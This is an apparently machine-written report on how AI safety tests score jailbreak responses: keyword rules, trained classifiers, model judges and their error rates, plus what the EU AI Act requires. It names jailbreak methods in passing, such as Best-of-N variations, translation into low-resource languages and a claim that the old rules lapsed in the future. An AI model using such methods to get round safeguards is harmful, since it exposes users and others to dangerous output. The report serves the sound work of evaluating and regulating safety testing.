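# Minimum standards for AI safety testing: what the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and Australia's guardrails leave undefined

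## What a safety test measures, and the classifier that scores it

A safety test of an AI system gives the system a set of inputs and counts how often its responses are unsafe. Developers run such tests before they release a model, and outside firms run them for clients. Governments have begun to ask for them too. The European Union does so in its AI Act, a 2024 law, the United States in the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Australia in a set of voluntary guardrails. Each count depends on thousands of judgments about whether a response is unsafe. Software usually makes these judgments, and it makes mistakes. Anyone who writes a binding standard for safety testing has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

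### One test, from inputs to decision

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its GPT-5.2 models, describes a typical safety test. OpenAI took requests for content that its policies disallow, inserted known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and gave the result to the model. It adapted the method from an academic test called StrongREJECT and dropped the prompts on which all its models had been consistently safe. Automated graders then checked each response against the relevant policy. The score is the share of responses that the graders did not find unsafe.

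Many testers publish the opposite figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs whose responses the classifier scores as failures. A classifier here means whatever does the scoring, however simple. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and found that 66 of them reported an attack success rate.

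One of the new models, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored worse on the jailbreak test than its predecessor. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the graders and the rest to what appeared to be a real decline on requests for illicit help, but the card gives no figure for either share. In another test, on image inputs related to self-harm, staff read the failures by hand, found that the grader had flagged acceptable responses, and concluded that the model met the requirements for launch. That decision relied on a correction to the scoring. Rereading the failures can lower the failure rate but never raise it, because it leaves out any unsafe responses that the grader passed.

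A safety test's results depend on its inputs as much as its scoring. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test come from an attacker model kept out of training, to help show how the system handles unfamiliar attacks. The card gives 95% confidence intervals for these results. It also warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult conversation sets do not represent ordinary traffic, and that readers should not generally compare the scores with those in older cards, partly because the graders have changed. Anthropic measures both how often its model Claude Opus 5 responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first measure alone.

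### Keyword rules, trained models and model judges

The oldest and cheapest scoring method is the keyword classifier, which looks for set words or phrases. A common version holds a list of refusal phrases and counts every response that contains none of them as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for fake news, writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. The response contains no refusal phrase, so the classifier counts it as a successful attack. A keyword rule can instead look for the language of a helpful answer. Failure-First, an independent project that tests AI systems for safety, found that its own rule of this kind reacted to style, so an offer of "some steps you could consider" triggered it even when the content was harmless.

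A trained safety model learns the distinction from labelled examples. Researchers often use Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. These models differ in what they assess. According to Wan and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 assesses whether the text itself is unsafe, while the HarmBench classifier assesses whether the response is an unambiguous instance of what the user requested. OpenAI's Moderation classifier has no category for misinformation, so it misses much of it. It also processes the response without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

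With a model judge, the tester prompts a general language model to do the scoring. The prompts that Wan and colleagues collected run from a single line asking for a harm rating between 1 and 5 to a rubric with many rules. Where the judge returns a rating, the tester still has to choose a cutoff, and this is no small matter. On one set of ratings, counting everything from 3 upwards gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, and counting only the 5s gave 1.3%. The instrument in such a test is therefore the model, its version, the prompt and the cutoff together, and a change to any of them may change the result. (The line between trained models and judges is soft. The HarmBench classifier is itself a language model that its makers trained further for this one task.)

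Of the 76 papers, 39 used a named safety classifier, 35 used a model judge and 14 used refusal phrases, often in combination. Only 13 used human annotators. The search covered academic venues up to June 2025, so the counts may not hold for commercial testing.

People rarely score the responses themselves because there are too many. One standard attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of each request, so testing 100 requests can produce up to a million responses from a single model. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mila and the Université de Montréal gathered 6,642 human labels, a large number for this field, to check model judges across four models and five attacks. Even these researchers used an automatic judge to screen the responses first and labelled only those it flagged, since nearly all the others would have been plain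 refusals.

Human labels are also uncertain. *Intent Laundering* (2026) had three experts label 100 responses as safe or unsafe, and any two experts agreed on 82% of them on average. The model judge agreed with the experts' consensus on 90%, which the paper cites as evidence that the judge is reliable. Comparing 90% with 82% makes the judge look somewhat better than it is. If the consensus was a majority vote, pairwise agreement of 82% implies that the average expert agreed with the majority about 91% of the time. The judge therefore performed about as well as one expert, which is still respectable, though with only 100 responses the figures could be off by several points either way.

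### The accuracy of the system and the accuracy of the instrument

Legal texts on AI mostly use "accuracy" to describe the system under test. Article 15 of the AI Act, for instance, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, which are AI systems whose use or product category places them under the Act's strictest design and testing duties. If the system ranks job applicants, its accuracy is how well it ranks them. The classifier has a separate accuracy, which is how often it is right when it marks a response as a failure or lets it pass. A bad classifier can give a very safe system a poor score or a dangerous system a good one.

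Failure-First argues that the classifier's accuracy is "logically prior", and this seems right. A provider's declared 95% safety rate mixes the system's behaviour with the classifier's errors, and nobody can separate the two without knowing how the classifier errs. OpenAI could attribute part of the drop for GPT-5.2 Instant to its graders only because it investigated.

### Error rates, worked through on 1,000 responses

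Suppose a tester collects 1,000 responses, of which 50 are real failures and 950 are safe. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the real failures, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it passes 90% of the safe responses.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe responses | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The tester sees only the bottom row, and reports a failure rate of 14%. The true rate is 5%. In general, with a true failure rate *p*,

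reported rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*),

which here gives 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14. The second term does the damage. There are nineteen safe responses for every failure, so a modest rate of error on the safe ones produces more flags than there are failures to find.

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are real failures, here 45 of 140, or 32%. The over-report rate is the remaining 68%. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, both depend heavily on how common failures are. If the same classifier scores 1,000 responses of which 500 are failures, it flags 450 of the failures and 50 safe responses. Precision rises to 90%, and the reported failure rate of 50% is exactly right because the 50 false flags cancel out the 50 missed failures. A classifier's precision on one set of responses is therefore little evidence of its precision on another.

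In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, humans labelled only the responses that a judge had flagged in a screening step. Those labels are enough to estimate precision, but not the sensitivity of the judge that did the flagging, because humans never saw the failures it missed.

The term "false positive rate" causes the most confusion. Its standard meaning is the share of safe responses that the classifier flags, or one minus specificity. Failure-First uses the term for its headline figure of 79.9%, which is an over-report rate. The two rates can differ widely for the same classifier and the same responses. In the example, the false positive rate is 10% and the over-report rate is 68%.

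*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) contains a different error. It uses the wrong denominator for a model judge's error rates. Two safety experts labelled 270 responses to check the judge, and the paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, commenting that the judge is rarely too strict. These rates are 26 missed failures and 10 false flags, each divided by all 270 responses. Together with the published precision of 94.4%, the counts imply roughly 195 real failures and 75 safe responses. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the real failures and flagged about 13% of the safe responses, so it was too strict considerably more often than "rarely" suggests. If a rule capped the "false positive rate" at 5% without naming the denominator, this judge would pass if false flags were divided by all responses and fail if they were divided by safe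 responses.

### Laws, standards, frameworks and guidance

Whether such a rule is binding depends on the kind of document that contains it. The AI Act is binding law, and authorities can penalise companies within its scope that do not comply. Its duties are general, and it leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which for AI come from a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the Official Journal of the EU cites such a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. Providers who do not follow it have to show compliance by their own means. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, argue that these standards need to combine detail and legal clarity with enough flexibility for a changing technology. For scoring safety tests, detail would mean naming an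 error rate and its denominator.

A voluntary framework, such as NIST's or the Australian guardrails, sets out what an organisation should achieve, and the organisation chooses whether to adopt it. Guidance is narrower and advises people on how to do a particular job. One example is NIST's draft AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft is intended for voluntary adoption. Voluntary texts can still acquire some legal weight. Failure-First says Australia's guardrails might affect what counts as "reasonably practicable" under workplace safety law.

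The most direct official advice on automated scoring, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is also guidance. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Australia, the European Union and the United States. It advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample and to check the grader for bias, but it sets no level of agreement that a grader must reach. It mostly covers tests of what models can do, and it expressly excludes red-team tests, including automated tests of refusals, where the classifier has to recognise harm. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), in which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources introduces the guidance to Australian readers, repeats that exclusion.

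### The claim to be tested

In a research memo of 23 March 2026, four months before that guidance appeared, Failure-First wrote that no law or other regulatory text "in any jurisdiction" sets a minimum standard for how testers judge whether an AI system is safe. It reasoned that the AI Act calls for "suitable" testing and "relevant" accuracy metrics without defining either for classifiers, that NIST's framework calls for measurement without prescribing a method, and that the Australian guardrail on testing does not define how to evaluate the results.

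The memo is a draft and carries a notice that it is research analysis, not a legal opinion. Failure-First, the project behind it, has wide experience of the problem and lists 140,794 graded results from 258 models. It also has a commercial interest, because it sells safety assessments, which *Introducing Structured Safety Assessments for Embodied AI* advertises as evidence for companies preparing to comply with the AI Act. The memo's claim is broader than its support, since it covers "any jurisdiction" but the argument for it rests on three texts.

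Even for those three, the answer depends on what counts as a minimum standard. On a strict reading, a text would have to set a minimum reliability for the classifier or specify the scoring method. On a looser reading, it would only have to require the tester to check the classifier against trusted labels and disclose its errors. The memo does not specify which reading applies, and a text could meet the looser standard but not the strict one.

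## How errors in scoring change a safety result

The memo's case for a minimum standard begins with a check of Failure-First's keyword classifier. In March 2026, Failure-First took 1,840 responses that the classifier had scored as successful attacks and gave them to a model judge, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge confirmed 370 (20.1%) as full or partial compliance with a harmful request, which makes the over-report rate 79.9%. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, was 0.097 on the 950 responses where both the classifier and the judge gave a usable verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

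In two other Failure-First comparisons, keyword scoring also gave a higher attack success rate than scoring with a model judge. In a collection of 1,154 responses, the rate fell from 36.2% to 15.9% when Failure-First sent the responses that keyword scoring had counted as successes to a model judge. The largest gap comes from 498 responses by five models to a single kind of attack, which claims that the date is far in the future and that the old rules have lapsed. A keyword rule that checked only how each response opened gave a success rate of 86.0%, while the model judge gave 1.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 2.9%. Many of the responses opened with an accommodating phrase and then declined.

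### Where the 79.9% comes from

The judge sorted the 1,840 keyword successes as follows.

| Judge's verdict | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 219 | 11.9% |
| Partial compliance | 151 | 8.2% |
| Answer to a benign query | 607 | 33.0% |
| Not gradeable | 379 | 20.6% |
| Refusal | 257 | 14.0% |
| "Hallucinated refusal" | 221 | 12.0% |
| Error | 6 | 0.3% |

The largest group, 607 cases, is partly a fault of the test set. The judge found nothing harmful in these inputs, so a helpful answer was the right response. The keyword classifier was wrong to count these answers as failures, but a test of resistance to attack should not have included the inputs. The 379 ungradeable responses are not proven false alarms, and Failure-First suggests that many lacked the context needed for a verdict. Without these two groups and the errors, 848 responses remain, and the judge confirmed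 44% of them. The over-report rate on gradeable responses to harmful inputs was therefore about 56%, which is still poor but well below the headline rate.

The 221 hallucinated refusals are harder to classify because Failure-First has defined the term in two incompatible ways. In one post, the term means text that looks compliant but lacks the harmful information, which would make these responses false alarms. In a longer analysis, it means harmful content presented as a refusal, which would make them real failures and raise the confirmed share from 20.1% to 32.1%.

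No human labelled these responses, so the 79.9% is strictly a rate of disagreement between two classifiers. Haiku reads the whole response and is much more credible than the other classifier, but nobody has measured its errors on this set. The sample is also narrow. Two very small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, produced 65% of the 1,840 responses. Haiku confirmed 9.2% of the keyword successes for one of them, deepseek-r1:1.5b, and 61.5% for another small model, smollm2:1.7b, so the average depends mostly on which models were in the sample.

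The kappa values deserve less weight than Failure-First gives them. For the five-model comparison, it reports a kappa of −0.001 and treats this as separate evidence that the two methods measure different things. But the value follows almost entirely from the gap between the two classifiers' rates. When the keyword classifier flags 86% of responses and the judge flags 1.4%, kappa cannot rise above about 0.005, even if every response the judge flagged was also a keyword success. The kappa of 0.097 has a milder problem. The judge could give four verdicts and the keyword classifier only two, so every case of partial compliance counted as a disagreement, although both had scored it as a success.

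### The wider count

In an analysis dated the same day, Failure-First extended the comparison to 4,875 responses. The over-report rate was 67.3%, and kappa, calculated on 3,218 of the responses, was 0.269. Counting both full and partial compliance as success would raise kappa to about 0.35. The larger sample is not obviously better, because it mixes verdicts from many judges, some of them very small models. One is qwen3:1.7b, which was 15% accurate as a grader, according to Failure-First's memo.

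The wider count has one advantage in that it covers missed failures, for which the March comparison with Haiku includes no figure. The judges found 69 successes (6.7%) among the 1,024 responses that the keyword classifier had scored as refusals. They found 1,327 successes in total, so the classifier caught about 95% of them. It also flagged about 73% of the responses the judges did not count as successes, and almost all its errors on this collection were false positives of this kind.

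Regrading does not move every model's result in the same direction. Failure-First found that it cut the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's Codex from 84% to 42%, but raised the rate for Anthropic's Claude from 4% to 30%. The 30% is rough because Claude's refusals sometimes described the harmful content while explaining why it was declining, and the judge counted many of them as compliance. The judge was a model with 1.5 billion parameters and an estimated error rate of 10 to 20% on long responses. The comparison still shows a weakness in the group's procedure, which accepts keyword refusals without review because 95% of them proved correct on average, and so would leave most of Claude's missed failures uncorrected.

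The breakdown by company shows how easily an over-report rate can mislead. The keyword classifier wrongly flagged 43 of roughly 189 safe responses from Anthropic's models, or 23%, so it was considerably more accurate on them than on those from a smaller company, Liquid, where it wrongly flagged 44 of roughly 67, or 66%. Anthropic's over-report rate was still higher, at 79.6% compared with Liquid's 42.7%, because so few of the flagged responses from its models were real successes. These counts do not support Failure-First's conclusion that keyword scoring penalises models that refuse well.

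### Why "80%" does not become "16%"

Failure-First turns these measurements into a rule of thumb in the memo. It writes that a reported attack success rate of 80% may reflect a true rate of about 16%, which is 80% multiplied by 20.1%. This calculation removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the missed failures. The omission would matter little in the wider count, where missed failures were only 1.4% of all responses, but it would matter a great deal for a model like Claude in the earlier comparison.

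A more serious objection is that 20.1% is a precision, so it cannot simply be carried over to a test in which failures are more or less common. Failure-First also carries over a precision, using the later figures, when it estimates that a benchmark reporting 60% probably has a true rate of about 19.6%. Yet the keyword classifier in that analysis flagged 73% of the responses that were not successes. With that error rate, a system that never failed would score about 73%, and no system could score as low as 60%. A benchmark that reports 60% must therefore have a classifier with a different error rate, and there is no reason to expect its precision to be the same. A sound correction needs the classifier's false-positive and false-negative rates, measured on responses like those in the test.

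The memo also assumes that the same correction applies when the system changes, so that a defence which appears to cut attack success from 80% to 40% really cuts it from 16% to 8%. Failure-First's own experiment suggests otherwise. The group ran ten attack scenarios on three models under four conditions, producing 120 responses. Three of the conditions added a defence to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

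| System prompt | Keyword classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| One-line safety instruction | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Five safety rules | 40.0% | 3.3% |
| Instructions for detecting attacks | 30.0% | 6.7% |

Adding defences made the keyword classifier less accurate. Models with safety instructions tended to discuss the attack at length before refusing, and the classifier counted this as compliance. When an attack demanded an answer in JSON, a structured data format, some models returned valid JSON with "refuse" in the action field. Failure-First had already written up a finding that simple instructions do not protect permissive models, but withdrew it along with two other claims. With 30 responses per condition, no difference between two conditions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the size of the defence effect remains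 uncertain. The experiment is still a good reason not to apply the same correction factor before and after a change to the system.

### Keyword scoring outside Failure-First

Other researchers have found gaps of similar size. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. The results were scored with a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier and a model judge that followed the StrongREJECT scoring instructions. One of the attacks translates the request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, for which models have seen little training data, and translates the response back into English. Across 150 cases, its success rate was 96.0% by refusal phrases, 62.7% by the trained classifier and 2.7% by the model judge. Of 50 final responses from one of the models, 31 were only the request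 translated back into English. These contained no refusal phrases, so they counted as successes under the first method.

The trained classifier's success rate did not always fall between the other two. It was zero for an attack based on fictional scenarios, which the model judge put at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues note that disagreement alone does not show which evaluator is wrong, and they had no human labels for the main comparison. Their closest substitute was an informal manual check in a side experiment. They put each of the 50 requests to Llama 2, unaltered, 100 times, and counted a request as a success if any of the 100 responses was scored as one. The success rate was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by the trained classifier, 50% by the model judge and about 42% by the manual check.

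Red teamers often score a request by the worst of many responses, which magnifies false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, a request that gets 100 safe responses will still be scored as producing an unsafe one 63% of the time.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that refusal-phrase matching correlated poorly with human labels and that most other automated methods tended to overstate attack success. Researchers still use phrase matching, mostly because it is free. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 refusal phrases as its primary measure for about 215,000 responses, though it also reports a model judge's results.

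### How accurate the model judges are

The obvious remedy is to replace the keyword classifier with a model judge, and the best judges now agree well with people. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated scorers with human labels on two sets of responses. The most accurate was JADES, which splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses, and on 95.2% of another 330, a set that never included plain refusals.

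That harder set of 330 contained 73 real successes, and the error counts here are reconstructed from the published rates. JADES missed 6 of the successes and wrongly flagged 10 unsuccessful attacks. The judge from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, gives a single overall verdict. It missed 18 successes and wrongly flagged 30 unsuccessful attacks, so its precision was 64.7% despite an accuracy of 85.5%. Mu cautions that both sets are in English and that each came from a team that had also built one of the six scorers. Even the JailbreakBench judge wrongly flagged only 12% of the unsuccessful attacks, compared with 73% in Failure-First's wider count, although that count used different responses and a different yardstick.

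*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. People labelled 6,642 responses that its screening judge, a model trained on StrongREJECT scores, had flagged. They found 1,437 of them harmful, a precision of 21.6% (the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round). This is almost the same as the 20.1% for Failure-First's keyword classifier. Four other judges, tested on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, did only slightly better than guessing, and changing the cutoff did not help much.

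The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Mu also tested a version of the StrongREJECT judge that prompts a general model with the scoring rubric. On the harder set, its published rates imply that it caught 65 of the 73 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 15 of the 257 unsuccessful ones, a precision of 81%. If only 1.8% of the responses had been real successes, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 22%. Real successes may well be that rare in Best-of-N, which makes thousands of tries per request. The near-chance results also come only from responses that one judge had already flagged. Most of those were harmless responses flagged by mistake, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary responses.

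Some of the disagreement is also about definitions. The people who labelled responses for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a willingness to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked, while the HarmBench classifier, one of the four judges, requires an unambiguous instance of what the user requested. A tester who runs Best-of-N still has to score exactly the mixture of responses on which the judges did badly. In the paper's leading example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after an adjustment for precision.

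### What changing the judge does to the result

The wording of a model judge's prompt can change the measured rate of harmful responses. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and gave them all to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge scored responses from six models to 400 HarmBench requests, producing 28,812 judgments. For DeepSeek V3, the rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Most of the difference came from phrasing. Among prompts with the same structure and framing, rewording alone moved the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. Prompts that described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" gave higher rates than those that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

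Rankings were more stable than rates. DeepSeek V3 stayed the least safe model and MiniMax M2 the safest under nearly all the prompts, but models in the middle often changed places. The rate moved by 39.6 points for copyright requests and by no more than 5.4 points for any other type of harm. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests but, on a rough calculation, accounts for about four-fifths of the overall movement. The 4.3-point movement for chemical and biological requests was still large relative to their average rate of 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels, so the study cannot show which wording was the most accurate.

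Changing the whole scoring method has a larger effect. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models on five benchmarks, each with its own requests and model judge, and scored the responses to every set of requests with all five judges. For the requests from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the same responses had an unsafe rate of 97% with the benchmark's own judge and about 12% with the judge from JailbreakBench. The ForbiddenQuestions judge is a language model, but it marks almost any answer as unsafe, so it behaves much like a search for missing refusal phrases.

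Across the 13 models, unsafe rates typically varied more when the researchers changed the judge (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points) than when they changed the requests (9.9 points). The difference held for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive because their sample is small. As in Zhang's study, the models in the middle of the ranking moved most, and one model tuned for finance spanned nine places out of 13. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud (an average rank correlation of 0.84) but very differently on privacy (0.29). A single pass mark for "harmful responses" would therefore rely on measurements that are fairly stable for some harms and very unstable for others.

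The instability is worst where harm is a matter of professional judgment. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, used six LLM judges to assess responses to about 350 queries in six languages. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it refused, was safe and gave enough warnings. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but handles more than two raters.

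On violence and other overt harms, alpha for the safety question ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. On financial advice and similar regulated matters, it was −0.04 in English, no better than chance, although pairs of judges gave the same answer 74% of the time. Alpha tends to be low when nearly every response gets the same label, so some of the low score is an artefact. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which is also the reference standard behind Failure-First's 20.1%, did rate most of the responses unsafe while the other judges rated them safe. Another judge rated an English response safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning that the English version also lacked.

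A model judge clearly improves on keyword matching for one type of error. It can recognise a long, polite refusal, a refusal inside JSON or an echo of the request. It helps much less with borderline content, where the answer depends on the definition of harm and the wording of the prompt. Adding more judges does not reliably fix this, because judges can share the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which its four judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong, and it provides a set of hard cases for stress-testing other judges.

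### False alarms, missed failures and who bears the cost

A false alarm makes a system look more dangerous than it is. It usually harms the developer first, by delaying a release or leading the developer to train the model to refuse harmless requests, and users then get a less useful product. A customer may reject the safer of two systems. Researchers may publish an attack that does not work or, as nearly happened with Failure-First's experiment, discourage people from using a defence that works. An insurer that relies on the test result may set the premium too high.

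A missed failure makes a system look safer than it is, and any resulting harm falls mostly on people outside the test, namely users and people whom others harm with the help of the system's output. Over-reporting attack success makes a model look less safe, but Failure-First says the opposite when it discusses manufacturers' safety claims. A manufacturer that relies on Failure-First's keyword classifier will usually understate its product's safety, except with a model such as Claude, for which the classifier missed more successful attacks than it falsely reported.

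Few of these studies measure missed failures. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked an automated set-up with three evaluators against 600 human-labelled attempts. The set-up agreed with the human labels 89.0% of the time overall, but it missed 11.4% of the real failures in the cyber category and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, a biology test that correctly identified 20 real failures would have missed about 10 more. The labellers were red-teaming specialists without expertise in the subject, so they may have overlooked some failures themselves.

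Missed harmful responses are also less likely to be found than false alarms. A developer with a bad score has a strong reason to reread the flagged responses and contest the false alarms, as OpenAI did with its self-harm test, but nobody has the same reason to read thousands of responses that passed. A standard that limited only false alarms would make this worse, because a classifier could meet the limit by flagging fewer responses, or none at all.

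## What the EU AI Act requires of tests on high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them and put them on the market, to test them against measures and limits that the providers choose themselves. It sets no limit on false alarms or missed failures, and no provision mentions the accuracy of the classifier or other method used to score the responses. Still, a few clauses together support an argument that a provider must know how its classifier errs.

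High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers the uses listed in Annex III, in education, law enforcement, public services and other areas. A language model that marks exams belongs to this group. The second covers products regulated by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is in this group if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. A general chatbot usually belongs to neither group, and Article 55 covers the most capable models behind such chatbots separately. The duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, so no provider can be in breach of them as of December 2026.

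### Article 9: limits set in advance

Article 9 requires a provider to manage risk throughout a system's life by identifying the risks of its intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", taking measures against them, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, in which three paragraphs deal with testing.

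Under paragraph 6, tests must help the provider find the right risk management measures, and must "ensure" that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Paragraph 7 allows providers to test in real-world conditions. Paragraph 8 requires them to test before the system goes on the market, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the system's purpose.

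A provider therefore may not run the test first and then pick a limit that the system happens to meet. This helps, but how much depends on what counts as defining a metric. The cutoff on a model judge's ratings can change the attack success rate more than threefold, so a provider could set its limit in advance and still pass by choosing the cutoff after seeing the ratings. The sensible reading is that a provider hasn't defined a metric until it has also fixed the classifier, its prompt and its cutoff. Zhang's results on the wording of judge prompts support this reading, but the Act's paragraph doesn't state it explicitly.

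The Act also does not define "probabilistic thresholds". The term could mean a limit expressed as a rate, in which case 4 failures in 100 responses satisfy a limit of 5%. It could also mean that the provider has to show, with some stated confidence, that the true rate is below the limit. Four failures in 100 would not show this, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%. The paragraph also sets no minimum number of inputs, so under the first meaning a very small test could be enough.

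### What happened to "suitable"

Failure-First's memo bases part of its argument on a requirement for "suitable" testing that it attributes to Article 9(7). The adopted Article 9(7) covers testing in real-world conditions, and the word "suitable" does not appear anywhere in Article 9.

The wording comes from the Commission's original 2021 proposal. Article 9(6) of that text required testing procedures to be "suitable to achieve the intended purpose of the AI system" and added that they did not need to go beyond what was necessary for that purpose. The legislators replaced this sentence with the one on real-world testing. They also added a paragraph earlier in the article, so the old paragraph 6 corresponds to the new paragraph 7. The memo seems to have combined the proposal's wording with the final Act's numbering. The proposal's next paragraph, on metrics and thresholds, is almost unchanged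 in the final Act, with "preliminarily defined" becoming "prior defined".

The old sentence partly limited how much testing anyone could demand, so the change matters less than it might seem. But the old sentence also set a quality standard for the testing procedure, and a regulator could have argued that a procedure with a broken classifier was unsuitable. The adopted text applies the word "appropriate" to the metrics and thresholds and has no equivalent word for the procedure. The memo's citation is wrong, but the final wording if anything strengthens its broader point that the Act does not define how good a test must be.

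### Article 15: an appropriate level of accuracy

Article 15 (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page) requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) cites the Commission's request for technical standards, which defines accuracy broadly as the system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed" and distinguishes it from statistical accuracy. Article 15 therefore covers a classifier that scores a test only if the classifier is also part of the product, for example as a filter that blocks unsafe responses before users see them, because its errors then become the system's errors.

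Paragraph 2 is the only one about how to measure accuracy and robustness. It requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology authorities. It places no duty on providers, so they will be free to ignore any benchmarks and methods that result. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

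Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use given to the deployer (an organisation that uses the system). The provider does not have to include a margin of error or explain who or what did the scoring.

Article 15 does not clearly cover jailbreak tests. These tests measure resistance to attack, so the closest provision is paragraph 5, which requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, but sets no measure or threshold. A legitimate user who jailbreaks the system is arguably not a third party, in which case the attack falls under foreseeable misuse in Article 9. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare metrics only for accuracy, although Article 13 separately requires the instructions to give the level of robustness and cybersecurity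 against which the provider tested the system. Those instructions might include an attack success rate, in whatever form the provider prefers.

### Annex IV and the quality of test data

The provider must also keep a technical file with the contents listed in Annex IV. The file must describe the testing procedures and test data, name the metrics, and include test logs and signed, dated reports. It must give the expected accuracy overall and for the particular groups of people on whom the system will be used. Point 4 of the annex requires the provider to explain why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system.

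Point 4 comes closest to requiring some account of the classifier. A provider would find it hard to explain why an attack success rate is an appropriate metric without saying how the responses were scored, and a careful reader would then want to know how often the scoring is wrong. But as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe, neither the Act nor existing technical standards prescribe what form the justification should take. Few people will read the justification, because the provider keeps the file for the authorities and does not have to publish it. A 2026 amendment simplifies the documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies and for those slightly larger (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

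Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. For a system that sorts images, the test data include the correct answers, so a wrong label is an error in the data. In a jailbreak test, the data are the prompts, and a classifier judges the responses later. It would be a stretch to call the classifier's verdicts test data, so Article 10 probably does not cover them. It could well apply to a reference set of human labels, but it does not require the provider to build one.

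The table sets out what these provisions settle.

| Provision | Metric | Threshold | Sample | Classifier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9(8) | Provider's choice, fixed before the test | Provider's choice, fixed before the test | Open | Open |
| Article 10(3) | – | – | Relevant and sufficiently representative | Covers errors in test data, probably not in later scoring |
| Article 15(1) | Open | "Appropriate level" | Open | Open |
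| Article 15(3) | Provider must declare it | Provider must declare the level reached | Open | Open |
| Annex IV | Provider must name and justify it | Provider must state the expected level | Provider must describe the test data | Open, unless the justification covers it |

### Four choices behind an accuracy figure, and a fifth

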